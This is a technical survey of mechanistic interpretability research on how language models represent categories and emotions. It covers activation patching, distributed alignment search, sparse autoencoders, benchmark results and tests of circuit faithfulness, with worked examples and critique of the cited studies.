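The rows of $W$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (1, 5), and $W$ has one row, (0.6, 0.8). The base's component along this direction is 2.6 and the source's is 4.6, so the patch adds 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base and gives (4.2, 2.6). The result matches the source along the chosen direction and the base along the perpendicular one. Training adjusts only $W$, not the language model's weights, until the patched model gives the answer that corresponds to the source.

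A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides the activation before anyone has specified a category. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation $x$ from a few active features out of thousands:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ its strength, $b$ a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. To swap a category, the researcher picks a set $F$ of features that seem to represent it and takes their strengths from the source:

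$$\tilde z=b+\sum_{i\in F}f_i(z')\,v_i+\sum_{i\notin F}f_i(z)\,v_i$$

### Turning a city into a country

Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, compared all three approaches on categories. Their benchmark, MIOE, covers two relations used in ontologies, which are formal schemes of classes and the relations between them. The "instance of" part has 1,099 individual things in 54 classes, such as Amsterdam in the class of cities. The "subclass of" part has 1,113 kinds of thing under 39 broader classes, such as flower, vehicle and food. Each class has its own attributes, which for a city include country, population and official language.

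In the main example, the base is Amsterdam and the source is Australia. After a successful patch, the model completes "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country", but still gives "Netherlands" as the country Amsterdam belongs to. The Cause score is the share of category prompts on which the patched model gives the source's class. The Iso score (for "isolation") is the share of attribute prompts on which it still gives a correct answer for the base. Both are averages over prompt templates, and their mean is the overall score, Disentangle.

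Zhang and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trying every layer. DBM and DAS normally train only on category prompts. The multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, also train on attribute prompts, where the patch should not change the answer. The table shows each method at its best layer, tested on subjects that were not in the training set.

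| Method | Instance of, 8B: Cause / Iso / mean | Subclass of, 8B: Cause / Iso / mean | Instance of, 4B: mean | Subclass of, 4B: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.472 / 0.352 / 0.412 | 0.584 / 0.210 / 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.409 |
| DBM | 0.441 / 0.409 / 0.425 | 0.528 / 0.334 / 0.431 | 0.406 | 0.429 |
| MDBM | 0.418 / 0.469 / 0.443 | 0.491 / 0.389 / 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.443 |
| DAS | 0.589 / 0.579 / 0.584 | 0.509 / 0.483 / 0.496 | 0.527 | 0.460 |
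| MDAS | 0.527 / 0.658 / 0.592 | 0.496 / 0.530 / 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.511 |

A patch that does nothing would have a mean score of about 0.5. The benchmark keeps only prompts that the unpatched model answers correctly, so this patch would score 1 on Iso and about 0 on Cause. A patch that turned Amsterdam into Australia in every respect would score about 0 on Iso and about 1 on Cause, which gives the same mean. The SAE and both masks scored below this baseline, and the best single-layer result, 0.592, was modestly above it.

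The SAE's result is only limited evidence about SAEs in general. The patch replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the missing part $\epsilon$ can spoil an answer even if the researcher has chosen the right features. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders, which had only two or four times as many features as the activation has coordinates.

The subspaces that worked best had 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions, out of 4,096 in the full activation, so the patch exchanged a quarter to a half of the activation at that position. In filter heads, by contrast, one direction accounted for nearly all of the difference between fruits and non-fruits. The two results are only loosely comparable, because a subspace in MIOE has to work for dozens of classes at once. Zhang and colleagues also tried no single-layer subspace smaller than 1,024 dimensions, so a much smaller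 one might have done nearly as well.

There was a trade-off between changing the category and preserving the rest of a word's meaning. Across the table's 8B results and a second test with new prompt templates, adding attribute prompts to the training raised Iso by 0.081 on average and lowered Cause by 0.052. The most extreme case was a DAS subspace in layer 8 of the 4B model, which had a Cause score of 0.668 for subclasses but an Iso score of only 0.182.

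Cause was low in the earliest layers and usually highest around the middle. In late layers, Iso was often high but Cause could fall almost to zero, probably because the model had already moved the relevant information from the subject to the end of the prompt. When Cause is that low, a high Iso score doesn't show that the category is cleanly separated, because the patch hardly affects anything.

Patching several neighbouring layers worked better than patching one. With a separate 512-dimensional subspace in each of four layers, DAS reached 0.667 for "instance of" (Cause 0.577, Iso 0.756) and MDAS reached 0.565 for "subclass of". For "instance of", patching 256 dimensions in each of four layers beat patching 512 in each of two, so the extra dimensions don't fully explain the gain. One possible reason is that after a single patch, later layers rebuild "city" from information the patch left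 in place.

### Why some categories are harder to change

Results varied widely between classes. Airports, countries, currencies and universities were among the easier classes, while bodies of water, geographical features, food, biological processes and materials were among the harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that the easier classes have regular, distinctive attributes (every airport has a code and a location), whereas the harder ones are broad and mixed. The two models tended to find the same classes easy or hard, so the differences are not just noise from one model.

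A class's role in the swap also mattered. National parks and tourist attractions did better as bases, while proteins and video games did better as sources. The correlation between a class's rank as a base and its rank as a source was only about 0.27 for "instance of" and close to zero for "subclass of". Some pairs worked much better in one direction. In the 8B model, giving an animal the category of an academic journal scored 0.742, but the reverse scored 0.194. Both directions should be about equally hard if categories were simply points at various distances from each other.

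Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the incomplete separation. The model may really mix a category with the details of its members, or the search methods may be too imprecise to find a clean boundary. A third possible explanation is the choice of questions. The attributes tested for flowers are blooming season, colour and pollinator. If a patch turned a rose into a vehicle, a model that used categories sensibly might stop giving the rose a blooming season. For birds, one attribute is the parent taxon, which nearly restates the category. An Iso score of 1 on such questions would suggest that the patch had changed little more than a label. The country of a city is a fairer test, because Amsterdam's location doesn't follow from its being a city.

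### Taxonomy or similarity?

A category is useful to a model partly because it lets the model make inferences, such as extending a property of birds to robins. Rodriguez and colleagues' questions about daxable dogs and corgis mixed taxonomy with similarity, but they also used DAS to test whether the two can be separated inside the model.

The dataset contains 4,032 pairs of nouns from 44 broad categories. Half pair a category with a real member, and half pair it with a non-member chosen to be either very similar or very dissimilar to the category. One measure of similarity came from people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out, and a second came from the contexts in which each word sense appears. By the first measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to "bird" than a penguin (0.82) is, so a model that relied on similarity alone would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins.

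The four models relied on more than similarity. On average they preferred "Yes" for members, even dissimilar ones, and seldom for similar non-members, although Llama 3 8B was an exception with the human-based measure of similarity. The probability of "Yes" still correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 by the human-based measure and 0.26 to 0.42 by the text-based one.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained DAS to find a subspace that represents "B is a kind of A". If the subspace holds this relation, swapping in its value from a source question about birds and orchids should change the answer to a base question about birds and robins from "Yes" to "No". At the best positions, the patched models gave the predicted answer for 80% to 85% of pairs when the non-members were chosen with the human-based measure. A patch with no effect would be right about half the time, because about half of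 the swaps call for no change. The best positions in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B were around the last token of the second noun, at roughly layer 10 in Mistral and roughly layers 10 to 20 in Gemma.

The harder test used only dissimilar members, such as penguins, and similar non-members, such as bees. Accuracy fell to 63–67%. With the text-based measure, it fell only from 86–90% to 81–85%. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained DAS on easy pairs, in which taxonomy and similarity agree, the learned subspaces transferred poorly to the hard pairs in every model. They conclude that information about taxonomy and similarity is fundamentally entangled.

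The results also fit a weaker conclusion. By the last token of the second noun, the model may already have combined taxonomy and similarity into an answer, and the subspace may hold only that answer. The patched models were right about as often as the unpatched ones, whose answers matched the taxonomy for 79% to 85% of these pairs. If similarity leads a model to the wrong answer about penguins and bees, swapping that answer will reproduce the mistake. Taxonomy and similarity could still be separate in earlier layers or at other positions, where a search for the final relation wouldn't find them.

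### How training ties a category to its properties

Sobotka and colleagues trained language models on text that included sentences about an invented taxonomy. The models could learn its categories only from shared properties, which suggests why it would be surprising if a word's category could be cleanly separated from the rest of its meaning. The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. Sentences about the taxonomy made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens over 5,000 training steps.

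They measured how far a model extends properties along the tree by its induction advantage. To calculate this for an entity, they took the log-probability of a property taught only for its nearest neighbour and subtracted the average log-probability of properties taught only for entities in other categories.

The advantage was mostly larger when the text was added later in training, so a model that has already learned more about language seems to pick up a new taxonomy more readily. Larger models did worse on the same data, learning the individual facts faster but extending them less along the tree. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately, while a small one stores what a group has in common, which takes less capacity. This explanation fits the learning curves, but they did not test it by varying how much a model could memorise, and the trend was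 clearest between the smallest and largest models.

They also changed the categories of existing words by training a model on one taxonomic tree and then on a second tree that regrouped the same names. The old grouping faded, but the model learned the new one less well than a model that had never seen the first. When the training text no longer included sentences about a taxonomy, the model gradually lost that taxonomy.

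Changing a category through the prompt was easier. In two models with about a billion parameters each, repeated examples that grouped the entities differently outweighed the grouping learned in training. The category a model applies in a given text may therefore differ from the one stored in its weights, and patching activations affects whichever one the model is using for that prompt. The taxonomies had eight entities and no exceptions, so the results may be less clear for natural categories.

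### Circuits made of features and neurons

Researchers can use smaller units to build circuits as well as to swap categories. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) treated each SAE feature and each autoencoder's reconstruction error $\epsilon$ as nodes in the model's graph. They estimated each node's effect on the output with integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does for edges, and kept the nodes and connections whose effects passed a threshold.

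Their main test was subject–verb agreement, which is a grammatical distinction rather than a semantic one. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes in a circuit of features accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. The features were also easier to interpret than the neurons. In "The girl that the teacher sees", some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect where the relative clause ends, and others promote verb forms that match the subject.

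The counts make the features look somewhat better than they are, because each error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely damaged the circuits. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. That is reasonable for grammar, but in a study of categories, the early layers may be where the model first represents "rose" as a flower.

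*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* disputes the comparison with neurons. Earlier tests treated coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, but each coordinate mixes the results of many internal units. The study instead used the values of those units just after the MLP's nonlinear step. That step acts on each unit separately, which is a reason to study the units individually. This change made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method (RelP), about 200 of these neurons reproduced the model's subject–verb agreement almost perfectly. They did about as well as SAE features, without reconstruction error.

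One case in the study comes closer to categories. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. The researchers traced 257 neurons and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The group for "state" in general is the nearest thing here to a category, and it was the only group that did not change the top answer at any strength they tried.

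Swapping groups of features can also change a model's answer. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B whenever their strengths rose and fell together across a prompt, and discarded features that are common in ordinary text. When they suppressed the group for the country in the prompt and amplified the group for another, such as replacing China with Nigeria, the model answered about the second country in 96% of cases on average. Using only the most important feature for each country worked 83% of the time, so knowledge of a country seems to be spread over several features. The test covered ten countries and three kinds of fact, and the researchers chose the relevant groups partly by hand.

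Deng and colleagues tried the same method on 26 animals, prompting the model for each animal's class, order or family. The feature groups were nested, so an angelfish's group on the "class" prompt generally lay inside its group on the "order" prompt, which lay inside its group on the "family" prompt. The researchers clustered the family-level groups to rebuild a taxonomy, which was very accurate for classes but contained notable mistakes for orders and families.

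The evidence doesn't yet show that the model refines a broad category step by step. Gemma 2 2B did the task poorly, and attempts to steer it with these groups also worked poorly, so Deng and colleagues left the experiment out of their main results. The links between features are only correlations within a prompt. A larger group on the "family" prompt shows that more features were active together, not that the model used the animal's class to work out its family.

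### Can a trained subspace create the effect it finds?

DAS searches for a subspace where an intervention changes the model's answer, so it may find one that the model doesn't normally use to produce its answer. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda raised this objection in 2023, and an activation with two numbers is enough to illustrate it.

Suppose the first number is -1 for cities and +1 for countries, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 for both, though later components would produce "country" if it were ever 1. The city's activation is (-1, 0) and the country's is (1, 0). DAS can choose the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the patched activation is

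$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

and the model answers "country". The patch has used the first number to detect the source's category and the second to change the output, although the model itself never connects them. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0) and has no effect, which exposes the problem.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, replied in 2024 that explanations most researchers would accept would also count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated the subspaces. The comparison with a whole-activation patch is not decisive, because a real category subspace can have more effect than the whole activation if the rest of the activation works against the new answer. Still, if patching the subspace has an effect and patching the whole activation has none, the difference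 needs further explanation.

Overfitting is a more ordinary danger, and here there is direct evidence. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, compared DAS with ordinary patching on sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" makes a following "her" ungrammatical. They used the simplest form of DAS, with a single direction $a$ of length 1:

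$$\tilde z=z+(z'\cdot a-z\cdot a)\,a$$

In Pythia 1B, ordinary patching gave much the same results when the test sentences used entirely new vocabulary. The DAS directions did not generalize to the new words, so DAS had probably fitted them to something specific to the training sentences. Even on familiar vocabulary, DAS understated the contribution of attention in the early and middle layers. It agreed better with patching when Kumon and Yanaka applied it to single heads.

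New vocabulary matters even more for categories, because a category consists of words (or the things they name) and a large subspace could learn many of them one by one. Some of the studies above include safeguards. Rodriguez and colleagues ran a control that trained DAS to make the model answer with the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No". Accuracy was always lower than with the real answers, so DAS could not impose just any mapping it was trained on. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, but it can't rule out a subspace that produces "Yes" through a route the model doesn't normally use.

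More powerful search methods need stricter checks. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the token and the subspace from a description such as "the country of a city". On RAVEL, the benchmark from which MIOE takes its Cause and Iso scores, this raised the average score in Llama 3 8B from 76.0% with MDAS to 84.7%. But if the network had access to the part of the prompt that specified the attribute, it could learn to patch only when the test required a change, without finding any subspace for countries. Sun and colleagues therefore hid that part of the prompt from it. They also made it pair individual tokens at test time, because during training it could blend activations from many tokens. In one set of experiments, three versions of the network scored about 94% with blending, but only the version trained with a moderate penalty on blending still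 worked when it had to pair single tokens.

MIOE partly addresses this problem by testing on new subjects, where MDAS scored 0.587 in the 8B model, and separately on new prompt templates, where it scored 0.542. But neither test holds out a whole class from training. A subspace trained on all 54 classes may have learned how to produce each class's name, which would let it pass both tests without containing a general representation of what kind of thing a word refers to. A better test would be to train on 53 classes and then try to change Amsterdam's class to the remaining one.

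## Does each emotion have its own mechanism?

A patch can change a model's answer by moving information that several categories share. For example, a story about rage and a story about grief have different labels, but both are emotional. An activation copied from the rage story to the grief story may carry information about rage specifically, or only the fact that the text is emotional, and the success rate alone may not be enough to tell which.

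### Stories with and without emotion words

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) gave ten models short descriptions of events and asked which emotion the person felt. They then copied activations at the last token from one description to another with a different emotion, five neighbouring layers at a time. They counted a patch as successful if the model then named the emotion from the first description.

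Patching attention output worked only in the middle layers (9 to 11 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B), and patching MLP output worked in slightly later layers. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention heads there collect emotional information from the text and the MLPs then process that information. Patching the whole residual stream worked from the middle layers to the end, although this is expected in the last layers.

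Stories of this kind often contain words such as "devastated" or "furious", so the patches may have moved traces of the words instead of the meaning of the events. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested this by comparing two sets of texts. The first has 80 texts from the collection that Tak and colleagues used, ten for each of eight emotions, all with explicit emotion words. The second has 96 stories that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without such words. One of the grief stories describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn.

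Each emotion in the second set appears in three settings. Grief, for instance, follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. The set also includes 96 neutral texts on the same topics. Keeman tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

### Why did the wrong emotion work better?

The table shows the patching success rates Keeman reports for three of the six models, each at its best layer. The last two columns give the rates for patches from texts with emotion words into stories without them.

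| Model | Both texts with emotion words | Both without | Mixed, same emotion | Mixed, different emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruct | 75.0% | 44.6% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 87.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 87.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

Patching between different emotions, such as rage into grief, succeeded for all 17 pairs of texts, while patching within the same emotion succeeded for only seven of eight. Keeman concludes that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then identifies the specific emotion from the story.

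That conclusion conflicts with Keeman's stated measure of success, which is whether the prediction shifts towards the source emotion. By this measure, a successful rage patch moves the answer from grief towards rage, as it would if the patch carried the category. The higher success rate would then be unsurprising, because a model that already answers "grief" has little room to move further towards it. Keeman's conclusion requires the model to still answer "grief" after the rage patch.

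The results of Tak and colleagues favour the simpler reading. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, which both studies used, copying the residual stream from around layer 10 onwards usually made the model name the source's emotion. (They patched several layers at once, so the comparison is not exact.)

To settle the question, a researcher would have to report which emotion the model names after each patch. The table shows the expected results for a grief story that the model labels correctly before patching.

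| Source of the patch | Patch carries the category | Patch carries only "this is emotional" | Patch has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another grief story | Grief | Grief | Grief |
| A rage story | Rage | Grief | Grief |
| A neutral text | No clear emotion | No clear emotion | Grief |

Patching from another grief story can't distinguish the three possibilities. Patching from a rage story shows whether the category transfers with the activation. If the answer remains "grief", patching from a neutral story shows whether the activation affects the answer at all.

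The sample is also too small to support a strong conclusion. In each model, the difference between the last two columns of success rates comes from one failure among 25 patches. If both kinds of patch were equally likely to fail, that failure would be in the same-emotion group 32% of the time. The pattern recurs in all three models, but this adds little evidence if the same pair of texts failed each time. The 17 different-emotion pairs also cover at most 17 of the 56 ways to patch one of the eight emotions into another.

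### Is detecting an emotion separate from naming it?

Keeman's evidence from probes is stronger. Keeman scores the probes with AUROC, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability that a probe ranks a random emotional text above a random neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5. For stories without emotion words, the probes scored 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models and reached their ceiling within the first 9% to 38% of the layers.

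Probes that had to tell the eight emotions apart also scored at least 0.999 when the texts contained emotion words. Without these words, they scored 0.933 to 0.954 in the two smallest models and 0.981 to 0.989 in the others. The set without emotion words had slightly more texts per emotion, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the drop. Probes can therefore use the models' activations to tell emotional stories from neutral ones even without emotion words, but those words make the particular emotion easier to identify.

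Keeman also checked whether the yes-or-no probe was just detecting vivid writing. In the instruction-tuned 1B model, the probe assigned 24 detailed descriptions of subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional stories. But Keeman had excluded danger, urgency and human stakes from these descriptions. The probe may therefore detect that something important is happening to someone, which is close to, but not the same as, emotional significance.

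A single mechanism that gradually adds information could explain all of this. Telling emotional from neutral text is easier than choosing among eight emotions, so the mechanism could reach the ceiling on the easier task first.

Keeman also removed the output of one layer at a time and measured how well the models named emotions. Removing the attention output of layer 9 in the instruction-tuned 1B model reduced accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on stories without them. The model was sensitive to the removal of any one of 12 of its 16 attention layers on the stories, but of only one on the texts with emotion words. In the larger models, hardly any single attention layer was critical for either set.

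These experiments compare two kinds of text rather than comparing detection with naming. Better evidence for separate mechanisms would be one intervention that stops a model from naming the emotion but not from detecting emotional text, and another that does the reverse. Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, describes ongoing work in which detection and naming occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream. That could make such interventions easier to design, but they would still be needed.

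### Where does context change sentiment?

Sentiment, the distinction between positive and negative, is simpler than a set of eight emotions, and researchers located it in language models earlier. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used short invented film reviews to look for a single direction that represents sentiment. They found similar directions in GPT-2 small with five methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS).

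In Pythia 1.4B, swapping only the activation's component along the DAS direction reversed the model's preference in all the invented reviews and in 53.5% of phrases from real ones. Random directions had almost no effect. DAS directions from the middle layers transferred best to real reviews.

Tigges and colleagues also found a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads collect sentiment from words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" and store it at a later occurrence of "movie". Other heads read it from both that occurrence and the original words to predict the answer. Commas also stored sentiment in real reviews. Removing the sentiment direction at every position eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%.

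Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched GPT-2 one layer at a time and measured the effect with a probe on the last layer that classified sentiment with 95% accuracy. Replacing positive words with negative ones had the strongest effect in layers 0 to 3, mainly at the words themselves. The effect also varied much less between sentences in these layers than in later ones. This supports the idea that early layers detect the polarity of individual words.

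Hatua then used 8,000 sentence pairs to test three hypotheses about how the model takes account of context such as negation and sarcasm, and rejected all three.

1. **The middle layers integrate context.** No kind of context had its peak in layers 4 to 7. Hatua counts eight kinds that peaked in layer 11 and seven that peaked in layers 0 to 2.
2. **Different kinds of context use different layers.** For 13 of 15 kinds, layers 9 to 11 contributed most. A clear exception was the type of film: "haunting" is praise for a horror film but not for a romantic comedy, and this effect was concentrated in layers 2 to 4.
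3. **Processing is distributed across layers.** Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. But Hatua first states this hypothesis the other way round, as a prediction that the effects concentrate in particular layers, and the results partly support that version.

The first two results also conflict, unless Hatua used different measures for the two counts. If the last three layers contribute most to 13 of the 15 kinds of context, at most two kinds can peak in early layers, but Hatua reports seven.

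The importance of the late layers is weak evidence about where GPT-2 integrates context. The probe reads the last layer, so a patch close to it may supply an answer that earlier layers have already computed. Some of the pairs only replaced one sentiment word with another, such as "incredible" with "abysmal", so they didn't test context.

Tigges and colleagues followed negated words through GPT-2 small and found signs of earlier integration. In phrases such as "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" started negative and became positive after a few layers. Across 27 examples, the activation changed sign between layers 1 and 10 for 78% to 100% of the negated words, depending on the method used to find the direction.

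In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a similar progression in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In early layers, the activation at an emotion word was similar whether users said they felt the emotion or said they didn't. In later layers, the activation for the negated version dropped to near zero. The researchers also took a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for pain and changed only the dose. In later layers, the activations moved further along the direction for "terrified" at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. The word "terrified" wasn't in the message, so the change came from the meaning of the dose in context.

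### Do anger neurons affect only anger?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, claim to have found a separate circuit for each of six emotions, mainly in Llama 3.2 3B. They studied how the model expresses emotions, not how it recognises them. The scenarios contained no emotion words, but the system prompt used in the search for circuits did, for example "Always reply in anger."

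For each emotion, they found a direction in the residual stream and selected the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to it. Removing only a few of these from each layer sharply weakened the emotion's signal, while removing random ones had little effect. They then took the emotion instruction out of the prompt and added that emotion's typical activation pattern to the selected components. The model's replies expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time. The circuits for different emotions overlapped little in their neurons (0.056 on average) but much more in their attention heads (0.454).

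The random controls show that the selected components matter, but not that each matters to only one emotion. Removing the anger neurons might weaken fear just as much. Adding the activation patterns succeeded, which is better evidence for specificity, but this may be due to the patterns rather than the neurons they were added to. Adding the anger pattern to the fear circuit would help separate these explanations.

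The method also partly explains the low overlap between neurons. To find each emotion's direction, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average activation over all six emotions. This removes whatever the emotions have in common, so a neuron that contributed equally to all of them would rank low in every circuit.

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, included the missing comparison. They studied three models that identify a speaker's emotion from a recording. After switching off the neurons selected for one emotion, they measured accuracy on that emotion and on the others. The difference between the two is

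$$\text{gap}_e=\Delta_{e,e}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq e}\Delta_{e,j}$$

where $\Delta_{e,j}$ is the change in accuracy on emotion $j$ after switching off the neurons for emotion $e$, and $n$ is the number of emotions. A large negative gap means that the damage is specific to the matching emotion.

Zhao and colleagues tried several ways to select 0.5% of the neurons, including taking those most often active for an emotion and taking those whose activity for that emotion differed most from their average across all emotions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

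| Model | Random neurons | Most active: same emotion / others | Most distinctive: same emotion / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +0.3 | -7.6 / -7.3 | -13.1 / +0.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | -0.5 | +0.3 / -0.6 | -13.6 / -1.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | -0.1 | -34.6 / -35.3 | -15.2 / -2.0 |

In Audio Flamingo 3, switching off the neurons most active for an emotion reduced accuracy on that emotion by 34.6 points and on the other emotions by 35.3 points, so the damage was not specific. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Switching off the most distinctive neurons did less damage, but accuracy on the target emotion fell 13.2 points more than accuracy on the others.

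The models therefore have some neurons that affect one emotion much more than others. This doesn't mean that each emotion has an entirely separate mechanism, because a search for distinctive neurons misses shared ones, and amplifying the distinctive neurons raised accuracy on the matching emotion by only two to three points. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) reports the same selective pattern for neurons that respond to emotions in faces.

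Other evidence suggests that emotions share much of their processing. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that process images, earlier attention heads specialised in groups of emotions, while later heads served all of them. Sofroniew and colleagues compared directions for 171 emotion words in Claude. The two main dimensions, which accounted for 26% and 15% of the variation, roughly matched how pleasant and how intense people consider the emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues) also found the pleasantness dimension in two open models.

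An emotion may also depend on a combination of judgements about a situation that it shares with other emotions. Llama 3.2 1B named anger more often when Tak and colleagues strengthened its direction for "someone else is responsible", and guilt more often when they weakened it. Changing the strength of one shared signal can therefore favour different emotions, without a separate mechanism for each.

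### Adding a third category

The same ambiguity can arise in any study of categories. Suppose a researcher patches an activation from "Diamonds are a type of" into "Roses are a type of", and the score for "flower" minus the score for "gem" falls. The patch may have carried the category of diamonds, or it may only have damaged the information about roses.

A control patch from "Cars are a type of" can separate these possibilities. If the activation carries the category, the diamond patch should favour "gem" over "vehicle", and the car patch should do the reverse. The researcher can measure this as

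$$\big[\text{logit}(\text{gem})-\text{logit}(\text{vehicle})\big]_{\text{diamonds}}-\big[\text{logit}(\text{gem})-\text{logit}(\text{vehicle})\big]_{\text{cars}}$$

where the subscripts give the source of the patch. If "gem" leads by 2.0 logits after the diamond patch and trails by 1.5 after the car patch, the result is 3.5. A patch that only weakens "flower" gives about 0, as does one that carries only the instruction to name some category. To check that the patch isn't simply carrying the word "diamonds", the researcher can repeat the test with "rubies" and "trucks".

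The tests of filter heads and of turning Amsterdam into a country already meet this standard, because an answer had to fit the source's category to count as a success.

The animacy experiments compared only people and inanimate things. A further experiment could use a source prompt where the next word should be an animal, such as "The field was grazed by the", and patch a component from it into "The bridge was flooded by the". If this raised the logits for people as much as patching from "The bridge was inspected by the" did, the component would probably carry something broader than "a person comes next".

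## How can one tell whether a recovered circuit is the real mechanism?

A control patch from a third category can show what information a single activation carries. A circuit is harder to check because it contains hundreds or thousands of edges, and a very different set of edges may reproduce the same behaviour.

Suppose a model gets from "Roses are a type of" to "flower" by two routes. Route A runs through an MLP in layer 2 and a head in layer 7, and route B runs through an MLP in layer 4 and a head in layer 9. The full model's clean and corrupted scores differ by 2.0 logits. Either route alone recovers 1.7 logits of that difference, but together they recover only 2.0 because layer normalisation shrinks the combined signal. In this invented example, four possible circuits would score as follows.

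| Circuit | Recovered by the circuit alone | Recovered by the model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 85% | 85% |
| Route B | 85% | 85% |
| Both routes | 100% | 0% |
| Route A and five idle edges | 85% | 85% |

### What each test can rule out

Routes A and B both reach the usual target of 85% faithfulness, yet they share no edges. A circuit with a high faithfulness score has everything it needs to produce the behaviour, but the model may have other routes.

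Removing the circuit from the full model can reveal other routes that produce the same effect. The model keeps 85% of the effect without route A, so route A, though sufficient, is not necessary. Only the two routes together are both necessary and sufficient. As with the animacy circuits, a circuit can also pass this removal test just because it includes the edge from the input to the first MLP.

Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, completeness, in their study of indirect object identification (IOI). Removing any part of the circuit should have the same result whether the researcher removes it from the circuit or from the full model. For a circuit $C$, a model $M$ and every subset $K$ of the circuit,

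$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the score. If $K$ is the head in layer 7, circuit A falls to 0% while the model keeps 85%, so circuit A is incomplete. The circuit with both routes keeps 85%, just as the model does. The difficulty is the number of subsets, which exceeds a billion for a circuit of only 30 edges. Researchers can test only a sample, or search for the subsets most likely to fail.

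Minimality requires every part of the circuit to matter. Testing for it exposes the five idle edges, but a simple version of the test would also discard a real route, because removing either route A or route B from the two-route circuit lowers the score only from 100% to 85%. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed the researcher to remove other parts first. Once route A is gone, removing route B lowers the score from 85% to 0%.

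Comparing the recovered circuit with random circuits of the same size rules out the possibility that any set of that many edges would work. This is a weak test, as the animacy study showed.

A researcher can also repeat the search on new samples of prompts to check that the circuit doesn't depend on the first sample. But the results can be misleading if the model has two routes for making the same distinction. If one route always scores slightly higher, the search may return it every time and miss the other. If the search alternates between them, the results will look unstable even though both routes are real.

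Held-out prompts test whether the circuit works beyond the examples used to find it. How much they rule out depends on how they differ from those examples. Prompts that only recombine the same words are an easy test, and even prompts with entirely new words will not expose a confound they share with the original examples.

### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned several of these ideas into statistical tests. Three of the tests were deliberately strict:

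- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the intact model's.
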